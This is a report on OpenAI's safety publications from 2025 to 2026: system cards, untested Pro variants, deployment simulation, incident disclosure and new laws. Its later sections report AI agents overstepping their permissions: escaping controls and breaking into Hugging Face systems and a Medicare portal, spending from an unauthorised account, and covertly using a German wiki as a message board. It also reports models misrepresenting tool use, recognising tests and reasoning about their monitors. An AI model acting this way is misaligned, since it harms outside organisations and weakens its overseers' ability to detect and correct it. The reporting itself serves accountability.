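OpenAI continued to publish reports on individual models alongside the Safety Evaluations Hub. Between June 2025 and November 2026, it published a safety document for nearly all of its main general-purpose models, including small ones offered only through the API. The clearest exceptions are the Pro variants, which cost more and use more computation on each answer.

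OpenAI's model names changed over this period. Instant models answer quickly, and Thinking models reason before answering. In GPT-5.6, Sol was the flagship, Terra was a cheaper option, and Luna was the fastest and cheapest. GPT-6 added Astra above Sol. Some release dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, which lists changes to the API, so those models may have reached ChatGPT slightly earlier. The table leaves out GPT-5.3 Instant and specialised models for coding, images and voice.

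| Model | Release | Safety document | Document date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | None of its own | – |
| gpt-oss (two open-weight models) | August 2025 | Full card | August 2025 |
| GPT-5, including mini versions and the API-only nano | 7 August 2025 | Full card, with some tests of the Pro setting | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 3 October 2025 | Addendum | October 2025 |
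| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | 12 November 2025 | Addendum | 12 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking | 11 December 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 card | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Full card | 5 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini and the API-only nano | 17 March 2026 | Addendum | Linked from the launch post |
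| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 24 April 2026 (API) | Full card, with some tests of Pro | By 4 May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 (API) | Full card | 4 May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026, after a preview | Preview card, then full card | 26 June and 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, new ChatGPT versions | August 2026 | Update | August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Full card | 3 September 2026 |
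| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Appendix to the Astra card | 22 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, new versions | October 2026 | Update | 7 October 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Autumn 2026 | Addendum to the Astra card | Autumn 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna, second new version | October 2026 | Addendum | 29 October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Full card | 17 November 2026 |

After May 2025, OpenAI published each model's document on or before the day of release in the cases where both exact dates are clear. In early 2025, customers had waited weeks for the deep research card and for GPT-4.1's scores on the hub. OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.6's limited preview 13 days before the general release. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, which is also the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card*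 (2026).

OpenAI uses its labels loosely, so they indicate little about how much a document contains. It titled the GPT-5.1 document an addendum, but a month later, in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, it called the same document the "GPT-5.1 System Card".

### What an addendum adds and omits

GPT-5.1 is a useful comparison for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI described it in similar terms, as a new version with mostly inherited safety work. The GPT-5.1 addendum reports tests for forbidden content, jailbreaks, and harmful requests that combine text and images, and ends with one paragraph on severe risks.

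OpenAI openly reports several declines in the new scores. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment, hateful language, sexual content, and self-harm requests with images. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every category of forbidden content, but it did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health, and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT).

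OpenAI added early measurements of emotional reliance from live conversations. These also suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was worse than the October model, though with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the prepared test conversations but improved in live use, and confidence in that improvement was high. OpenAI released both models and said it was investigating further.

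The GPT-5.1 addendum leaves out many topics from the GPT-5 card, including sycophancy, factual errors, deception and conflicting instructions. It also has no tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's fast model was worse than its predecessor at following higher-priority instructions when instructions conflicted, and promised a fix. The addendum doesn't show whether the fix worked.

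The addendum gives conclusions about severe risks but no scores. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1 as High for biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it wrote that tests on near-final versions showed no "plausible chance" of the model reaching High.

Carrying over a High rating is fairly safe because the model keeps the stricter safeguards whether or not it needs them. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High as a precaution, without definitive proof that it could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A conclusion that a model is below High deserves more scrutiny because a mistake would leave those safeguards off. The addendum gives readers no way to check that conclusion.

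A document like this for GPT-4.1 would have been short and easy to produce. Unlike the hub, which offered only scores, it could have stated a conclusion on severe risks. It could also have compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o on the same version of each test, which would have settled whether GPT-4.1 was really weaker against jailbreaks.

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covered far more. It includes severe-risk tests and a pilot study that addresses a weakness of the hub, whose scores gave little indication of how models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI took users' anonymised conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and used an automatic grader to label the answers. From these labels, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, meaning about five in 10,000 would break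 it. The estimate excludes the effect of ChatGPT's filters and assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI also announced that it would drop two groups of tests, on which results had just got worse, from future cards until it had better versions. The tests measure how well a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did markedly worse on them than GPT-5 Thinking. After reading samples by hand, OpenAI attributed much of the decline to faulty grading. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI admitted that it could not rule out every alternative.

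### Whether OpenAI used the frontier argument again

OpenAI does not appear to have used "not a frontier model" again as a reason to publish nothing, though several later models would have qualified for that exemption at least as well as GPT-4.1 did.

The GPT-5 card covers gpt-5-thinking-nano, which OpenAI made for developers and described as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano. On SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, it answered 11% correctly and 31% incorrectly, so it declined to answer most questions. Developers considering the model for looking up facts could see these results on launch day.

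GPT-5.4 nano is an even closer parallel because it was a separate release, available only in the API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* recommended it for simple work such as sorting and extracting data, and listed its price as $0.20 per million input tokens. It solved 46.3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 75.1% for GPT-5.4. It was clearly not a frontier model, yet the launch post referred readers to a system card addendum for both small models.

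GPT-5.5 Instant got a full system card although it was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which was already available. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports several kinds of biology and hacking tests. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the model beat the median expert's score of 22.1%. On 108 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, it scored below the experts' 54%. OpenAI treated it as High for both biology and cybersecurity, the first Instant model to get either rating.

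The everyday safety results were mixed. Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, the model had statistically significant declines in its scores for gory content, from 0.867 to 0.703, and sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806. Its score for hateful content fell more than its score for sexual content, from 0.904 to 0.827, but OpenAI did not find that decline significant, probably because the test set was smaller. The model also did worse against attackers who adapt over a long conversation. OpenAI called that result "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test.

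These ratings weaken Heidecke's comparison of GPT-4.1 with o3. The comparison was reassuring only because o3 was below High. Once a company's best models are above the threshold, a weaker model may be above it too. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating even GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its three new models, as High for biology and cybersecurity.

The same ratings suggest a less flattering explanation for the later documents. By 2026 the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to assess its cheap models anyway, and new laws were beginning to require reports. These requirements can't fully explain the change, because GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.1 Instant appeared in safety documents in 2025, before any Instant model was rated High. OpenAI seems to have changed its practice first and later gained stronger reasons to continue the new one.

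Even GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, had three documents in under six weeks. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists an appendix on Sol and Luna added on 22 September. Two more documents on Luna followed on 7 and 29 October. The first of the three, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), was broader than the GPT-5.1 addendum, with sections on prompt injection, health advice, factual errors, users under 18 and whether the models obey restrictions and warnings.

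### Gaps among smaller releases

OpenAI updates the Instant models in ChatGPT without giving them new version numbers, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In 2026 its changelog recorded such updates on 10 February, 16 March, 28 May and 24 June, each in a sentence or two with no safety results. OpenAI later included scores for the May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in its August document. Unless OpenAI had already published those scores elsewhere, people used the May version for at least nine weeks, and the June version for at least five, before they could see them.

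OpenAI released the voice model GPT-Realtime-2 in the API in May 2026, then GPT-Realtime-2.1 and a cheaper mini version in July. It is unclear whether any of them got its own safety document. OpenAI describes the mini version as a distilled model, a type that its framework partly exempts from new safeguards. However, the GPT-6.2 card from November has a section on safeguards for realtime models.

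It is also unclear whether OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which its website lists among its latest models. In late November, the updates on the front page of OpenAI's system card site included an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra but nothing for GPT-6.1 Sol. That list also omitted the GPT-6.2 card from a week earlier, so Sol's absence is only weak evidence that it has no card.

### The Pro variants

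OpenAI launched o3-pro on 10 June 2025 for ChatGPT Pro and Team subscribers. The company claimed it was its most capable model yet, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI releases o3-pro, a souped-up version of its o3 AI reasoning model*. That claim made it hard for OpenAI to argue that o3-pro was too far from the frontier to need a system card. The company instead said that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and referred readers to the system card it had published for o3 and o4-mini in April.

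Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI adviser who had criticised the deep research launch, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model is not the only thing that matters. This matched the definition OpenAI had given in 2023. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should just say so. He added that "lax processes/corner-cutting/groupthink get more dangerous each day".

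Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "I want o3-pro on those charts," arguing that a system card is full of test results and that o3-pro's were presumably different from o3's.

OpenAI has not published exactly how its Pro variants work. It describes the one in GPT-5 as the ordinary reasoning model with "parallel test time compute", which generally means that the model works on a problem several times at once and the system selects or combines the results. The best argument for a shared card is that customers can do something similar themselves by putting the same question to the ordinary model many times and having a model pick the best answer. If the ordinary model is safe even when customers do this, the Pro variant should be safe too. But customers can't fully imitate the Pro variant, because OpenAI's API hides the full reasoning behind each answer.

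The scores can still differ. For example, if a model solves a hard biology problem in 10% of its attempts, a system that runs ten independent attempts and always recognises a correct one will succeed 65% of the time. Real systems gain less, because they sometimes pick the wrong answer and their attempts tend to fail in similar ways.

How well OpenAI's ordinary tests capture this gain depends on how many attempts they allow. Its hacking tests for o3 allowed twelve tries, so they already capture much of the benefit of repeated attempts, while a test that grades one answer per question does not. The effect on refusals is unclear. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, about 10% of sets of ten answers will include at least one bad answer, which the system might either discard or select.

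OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in the GPT-5 card. It did not rerun its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking to be "strong proxies." It made an exception for biology and tested both models, explaining that parallel computation can raise some scores and that gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold. The exception is sensible because extra computation matters most when a model is close to a threshold.

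The rule is harder to find in later documents. The introduction to the GPT-5.2 update names only Instant and Thinking, and the GPT-5.4 card covers only Thinking, although OpenAI released a Pro version alongside each. OpenAI published some of GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on tests of general ability, evidently because it thought customers deciding whether to pay for Pro needed them, but it published no separate safety results for that model.

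Two outside researchers criticised these gaps in March 2026. They had noticed them after accidentally spending $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did considerably better than Thinking. On questions about scientific figures, it scored about 78% without tools, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 using tools. Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro, and the researchers' best guess was that during those weeks OpenAI had been selling the world's most capable model for potentially dangerous biology without any public safety tests of it.

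They did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests also protect its Pro models. They worried about the precedent and about researchers underestimating what the best available systems could do.

The researchers then corrected their claim that nobody seemed to have raised the problem before, after a reader pointed them to the earlier discussions of o3-pro and GPT-5. They also accepted that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra computation around it. They still recommended that an existing organisation set up a team of one to three people to test new models soon after release.

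The correction rules out the most alarming reading, that OpenAI had released an entirely separate and untested model, but it does not answer the complaint about biology. OpenAI had tested GPT-5's Pro setting on biology because the ordinary model was near the High threshold, and by GPT-5.4 it was treating the ordinary model as High. The extra test was arguably unnecessary by then because the stricter safeguards were already on, but outsiders could not see how much closer the Pro version was to Critical, a higher threshold in the framework.

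According to the GPT-5.5 card, as quoted by the website 4o4-ai, OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 Pro separately "in certain cases", when parallel computation "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". Otherwise, it uses the ordinary model's results for both. The policy is similar to OpenAI's approach for GPT-5, but OpenAI still decides which cases qualify for separate testing.

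With GPT-5.6, Pro became a mode that developers can switch on. The new models also had a "max" setting that spends longer on a task and an "ultra" setting in which several agents work in parallel, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In its August update, OpenAI described a better approach than publishing a separate card for every combination. It tests everyday safety at the lowest reasoning setting on offer, which most people use, and dangerous capabilities at the highest. The statement doesn't make clear whether the highest setting includes parallel attempts.

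OpenAI had applied the same caution more plainly in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant. It offers that model at a low reasoning setting but assessed its hacking ability at a much higher one. For o3-pro, by contrast, it had used results from a weaker setting to represent the stronger one it was selling.

OpenAI's treatment of Pro in the GPT-6 generation is less clear. None of the seven safety points that open the GPT-6 Astra card concerns a Pro variant. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 as two models, Astra and Sol, with no separate model named Pro. The dispute about missing Pro cards may be ending because OpenAI has stopped selling Pro as a separate model. If so, it would still be unclear how thoroughly the company tests the strongest settings.

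### How outsiders rated the documents

A model can have a long system card and still score badly for transparency. In December 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a new edition of its transparency index, which is based on a fixed list of questions about how AI companies build and release their models. CRFM assessed OpenAI on o3 and o4-mini, which had a full system card.

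In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned one point on the first 28 questions, which concern training data, computing power and environmental impact. It got the point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. The company did not disclose how much training data it used, which languages the data was in, what hardware it trained on, how long training took or how much energy training used.

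When asked how it acquires data, OpenAI submitted the standard paragraph from its system card. The graders gave it no point because the exact methods were still unclear. Some questions cover information that a company might reasonably regard as a commercial secret, but others do not. For example, OpenAI could have earned a point by naming who provided its computing power.

These questions address a different issue from the dispute over GPT-4.1, which was mainly about safety testing. A card for GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's usual style would have filled few of the gaps that Stanford found, and OpenAI's later cards did not fill them either. The cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant repeat the paragraph on training data almost word for word, and the GPT-6 Astra card cuts it to one sentence.

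A narrower assessment was more favorable to OpenAI. *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, graded the public summary of training data that OpenAI had published for its cheapest GPT-5.6 model. EU law requires this type of document. On scales of 0 to 100, the summary's presentation as a document scored 87 for transparency and 66 for usefulness. The general information section scored 67 for transparency and 91 for usefulness, but only 48 for clarity. Stanford and AIAL used different questions, so comparing their scores can't establish how much OpenAI improved, but OpenAI was publishing some information about training data outside its system cards, even for a small model.

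In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, called OpenAI's card "a light read" by his standards and wrote that it lacked many things found in Anthropic's cards. He was more complimentary about some of the GPT-6.2 disclosures. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement, which none of its earlier publicly released models had done, and for reporting plainly that resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

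Mowshowitz's main worry about the GPT-6.2 card was how far readers can trust the results, a problem that publishing more scores would not solve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz argued that such tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so a similar score may hide worse behaviour.

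## The Deployment Safety Hub and incident reports in 2026

OpenAI now publishes its system cards on a dedicated website, the Deployment Safety Hub, where it says it is sharing its technical safety work, including "the risks we measure, and the steps we take to improve over time". The site probably opened around March 2026, because the newest card listed directly on OpenAI's general safety page was from February.

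In late November the front page listed eight recent documents. They covered more than chat models and included cards for an image generator, a model named GPT-6 Cyber and a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

Each card is a web page with numbered sections, and OpenAI also offers some as PDFs, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A PDF lets readers keep a dated copy of the scores in case the web page changes. OpenAI also records changes in some of the cards. In the GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September, OpenAI noted on 22 September that it had corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. Another entry covers changes to the section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone is grading or monitoring it. OpenAI reworded the section to stress that OpenAI can measure this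 only when the model puts such thoughts into its written reasoning, and removed a chart that it thought confusing.

It is unclear how many older cards OpenAI copied to the new site. According to ConductAtlas (2026), OpenAI's general safety page still listed cards going back to GPT-5 in September 2026, but a new "Load more" button had replaced the older ones, including the card for o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4.1 was not on that list before or after the change, and it is not among the recent documents on the new site's front page. OpenAI does not appear to have written an entry for it later.

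### Compared with the 2025 hub

| | Safety Evaluations Hub, May 2025 | Deployment Safety Hub, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A selection of text models, including GPT-4.1 | Most main models and many specialised ones, but apparently not GPT-4.1 |
| Results after launch | Promised "periodically" | Dated documents for some new versions of released models |
| Comparing models | Many models side by side on one test | Usually a new model beside a few recent ones |
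| Severe risks | Nothing | A rating for each model, often with test results |
| Record of changes | Date of the last update | Dated change logs in some cards |

The new site is better than the hub on every point except comparison, which was the hub's main attraction. Readers have to open one document after another, and the scores in them often aren't comparable. In an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones unless they appear in the same table. Mowshowitz complained in his review of the GPT-5.6 card that he often could not tell whether a score was good because so many of the methods had changed.

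GPT-4.1's worst result on the hub was its score on StrongReject, a jailbreak test. In March 2026 OpenAI replaced that test with a harder one, in which a simulated attacker probes the model and adapts over a whole conversation. The change was reasonable because the old test was nearly saturated. But when OpenAI introduced the new test, it discussed only three models, the oldest being GPT-5.1 Thinking, so developers still using GPT-4.1 can't learn from it how much safer a newer model would be.

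### What an update to a released model reports

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept the July versions. The update published that day labels the models by month, so readers can tell which version a score belongs to. OpenAI similarly put the month in the title of its October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

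In the August results, both models did about as well as the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in most categories of forbidden content on the Production Benchmarks, the harder test conversations. The exceptions were gore for both models and sexual content for Sol. OpenAI then describes extra protections outside the model for both kinds of content, which suggests that these results were worse.

Sol also did significantly worse on self-harm in long conversations with a simulated user who pushes for bad answers. But OpenAI had already tried the model on live traffic and seen no increase in bad responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would look into why the simulated and live results differed.

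The update includes OpenAI's first tests of how its models treat users under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI describes "gains" in two categories but says it found no statistically significant differences from the earlier models, so the gains may be due to chance.

Accuracy improved much more. OpenAI tested it with three sets of difficult prompts and a grader that could search the web. Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna made about 60% fewer on medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. These prompts are closer to what people ask ChatGPT than the obscure trivia of SimpleQA, which the 2025 hub used. However, one set consists of conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, which favors any new model.

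OpenAI corrects scores on health questions for length because long answers tend to get higher scores from the grader. Few readers could have worked out this correction from a chart showing only the final score. In HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, which lowered its score by 2.6 points to 54.0. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 after the same correction.

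The update also repeats the assessment of severe risks. OpenAI rated both models High for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity, and below High for AI self-improvement. In biology, each model passed OpenAI's warning level on three of the four tests for High. OpenAI says neither model passed the warning level on either of two tests for Critical, the next threshold, but its overview lists three tests for Critical. Despite this discrepancy, OpenAI disclosed more about the dangerous capabilities of a routine ChatGPT update than it had about those of GPT-4.1 at launch.

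### Estimates from replayed conversations

In the pilot study in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, the new model rewrote the last answer in real conversations. OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation. It estimates before release how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, which neither the 2025 hub nor the Production Benchmarks could show.

The result can differ greatly from a score on hard prompts. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is as difficult as those in a benchmark, and a model fails on 30% of these and never on any others. It will score 0.70 on the benchmark, but users will see a failure in only three of every 100,000 conversations. Now suppose a new version fails half as often on the difficult conversations but also fails in one of every 1,000 easy ones. Its benchmark score rises to 0.85, while users see about 100 failures per 100,000 conversations. Hard prompts are still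 better for testing what happens when someone is determined to misuse the model, or when a rare failure would be very serious.

In the pilot, OpenAI estimated rates of both deceptive behaviour and forbidden content. It used these estimates mainly as warning signs, and would have investigated further if results in an important category had become much worse.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a fuller test of the method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 Thinking and its successors up to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers estimated the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour and compared them with the rates measured after release.

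The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the harassment estimate for GPT-5.4 was off by that much, the true rate was about three or seven violations per 10,000 outputs, instead of just under five. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger, which is a problem if a company wants to base a release decision on one alarming estimate. OpenAI traced much of the error to imperfectly reproducing the conditions in ChatGPT (for example, web searches return different results later), and it expects it can reduce this. The other source of error is that people may use a new model differently from the old one.

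The researchers registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they knew the outcome. They made the predictions for earlier models afterwards, so those are weaker evidence. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half after a release, replaying conversations predicted both the direction of the change and the new rate better than the hard prompts did. OpenAI says it uses those hard prompts for its system cards and launch decisions.

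The study also bears on Mowshowitz's worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. When asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of the conventional tests. Replaying conversations might therefore catch behaviour that a model suppresses when it notices a test. In one case that OpenAI re-examined, replaying would have caught a new problem before release: GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

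OpenAI also tried the method on agents. It replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 to preview how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company. Giving a new model access to live systems would have been dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. When this simulator had access to the original files and a store of past responses, an automated judge could hardly tell simulated tool use from real tool use. In this preview, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

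OpenAI says the method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would still see it regularly. The researchers also replayed only one answer per conversation, so a model that drifts slowly over many turns could look better than it is. Some behaviours show up only in a model's written reasoning, which future models may learn to keep uninformative.

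Mowshowitz welcomed the shift towards ordinary use in the GPT-5.6 card, because he cares less about whether someone can trick a model into making a hateful statement than about how often it makes one in practice. OpenAI has not used the method in every document; for forbidden content, the August update reports results only for hard prompts.

Outsiders can't check these estimates directly because the conversations are private. As a substitute, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real traffic. Across all the models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were within a factor of about three on average, which is accurate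 enough to tell a common problem from a rare one but too rough to detect a modest change between two versions.

The errors were about 37 times larger for agentic behaviours, such as misreporting which tasks the model had finished, than for other behaviours. Chats from 2023 contain little agentic work.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. They conceded that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Changing the judge to o3 made almost no difference, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Even so, the approach gives outsiders a cheap way to examine models that have no system card. While GPT-4.1 remains available in the API, anyone could run it and newer models on the same WildChat conversations and compare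 the results.

### Reports of individual incidents

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its controls, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then set up a web page to disclose cases where its models had acted without permission. It drew more criticism in September over agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks.

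OpenAI answered that the field had no standards for reporting such events. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said it needed rules for sharing incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". System cards cover those properties, while an incident report describes something a model did on a particular day, sometimes before release.

On 16 September OpenAI published its first six reports under a new procedure, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described in detail. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks:

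- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will report it publicly within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will report it within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, as complex cases involving other organisations generally will, the process takes longer.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and similar obligations can delay the details. Employees who want a case disclosed and are overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI said it would lean towards disclosure even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

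These promises are much firmer than the hub's "periodically", but the most serious cases are the most likely to end up on the slow track. OpenAI also has deadlines under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it has signed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The code requires it to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. Those reports go to regulators, not the public, and a case like the wiki posts, with no obvious harm, fits neither category well.

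By 16 October, the page listed 19 cases, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The reports explain what the model was supposed to do, what it did instead and what OpenAI changed as a result. Some describe passages of the model's reasoning. In more than one case, the reasoning addressed whether an action was ethical or permitted, and the model then took the action. OpenAI labels the worst cases "critical", including two of the four it added that week.

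Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. Forlini puts the earliest in January, while Fried and Sabin had dated one of the first six to October, presumably because that report covers two occasions. The most recent happened on 6 October, so OpenAI published it within ten days.

Much of the delay came before any deadline could apply, because OpenAI did not know what its models had done. It learned of three of the four June cases only in August or September. The company said it had since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic and cut models off from the live internet during that work. If the monitoring works, it will speed up reporting more than the deadlines will. Still, any case found in August and published in mid-October waited at least six weeks, far longer than 12 business days, though the new procedure did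 not exist when OpenAI found such cases and some of them involved other organisations.

One of the cases shows that a system card cannot include incidents the company has not yet noticed. On 26 June, the day OpenAI published its preview card for GPT-5.6, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money during a test from an account it was not authorised to use. OpenAI discovered this in September, two months after it published the full card.

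### Late notice in the Australian Medicare case

The strongest criticism of OpenAI's reporting came from the Australian government. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The government said no personal information was involved.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timing from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

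- 19 June, Australian time: the agent breached the portal.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of past test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox.

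Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that the way it had done so was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). (That article puts the breach in July, but the tabled documents put it in June.)

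OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency. It may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days. The remaining 29 are harder to defend, because the company had a record of the incident and still hadn't told the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

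The government was also slow. Word of OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. OpenAI contributed to that delay by writing to a public inbox, since a phone call to a senior official would probably have avoided much of it.

OpenAI introduced its new procedure six days after the email, and it probably would not have helped much. A break-in at a foreign government's website is the kind of complex outside case that goes on the track without a fixed deadline. If the deadline of twelve business days had applied from 12 August, it would have fallen on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI wrote to the agency. The procedure also allows an early notice, which would have helped if OpenAI had sent one.

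None of the six reports that OpenAI published on 16 September described the Medicare breach, although the company had known about it for at least five weeks. OpenAI had good reason to wait, because Services Australia had confirmed the weakness in its portal only the day before and was still securing it. But the delay meant that Australians first heard about the breach from their prime minister, eight days after OpenAI announced its new commitment to disclosure.

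## Laws that say which models need a published report

In April 2025, no law specified whether GPT-4.1 needed a published safety report. California now has such a law, the European Union has begun applying its own rules, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three classify models mainly by how much computation was used to train them, a figure OpenAI has not published for GPT-4.1.

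### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The definition doesn't depend on how a model compares with other models, so OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 would not affect whether GPT-4.1 counts as a frontier model.

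The law places its heaviest duties on companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a rulebook written for SB 53 and the EU code of practice. It is separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

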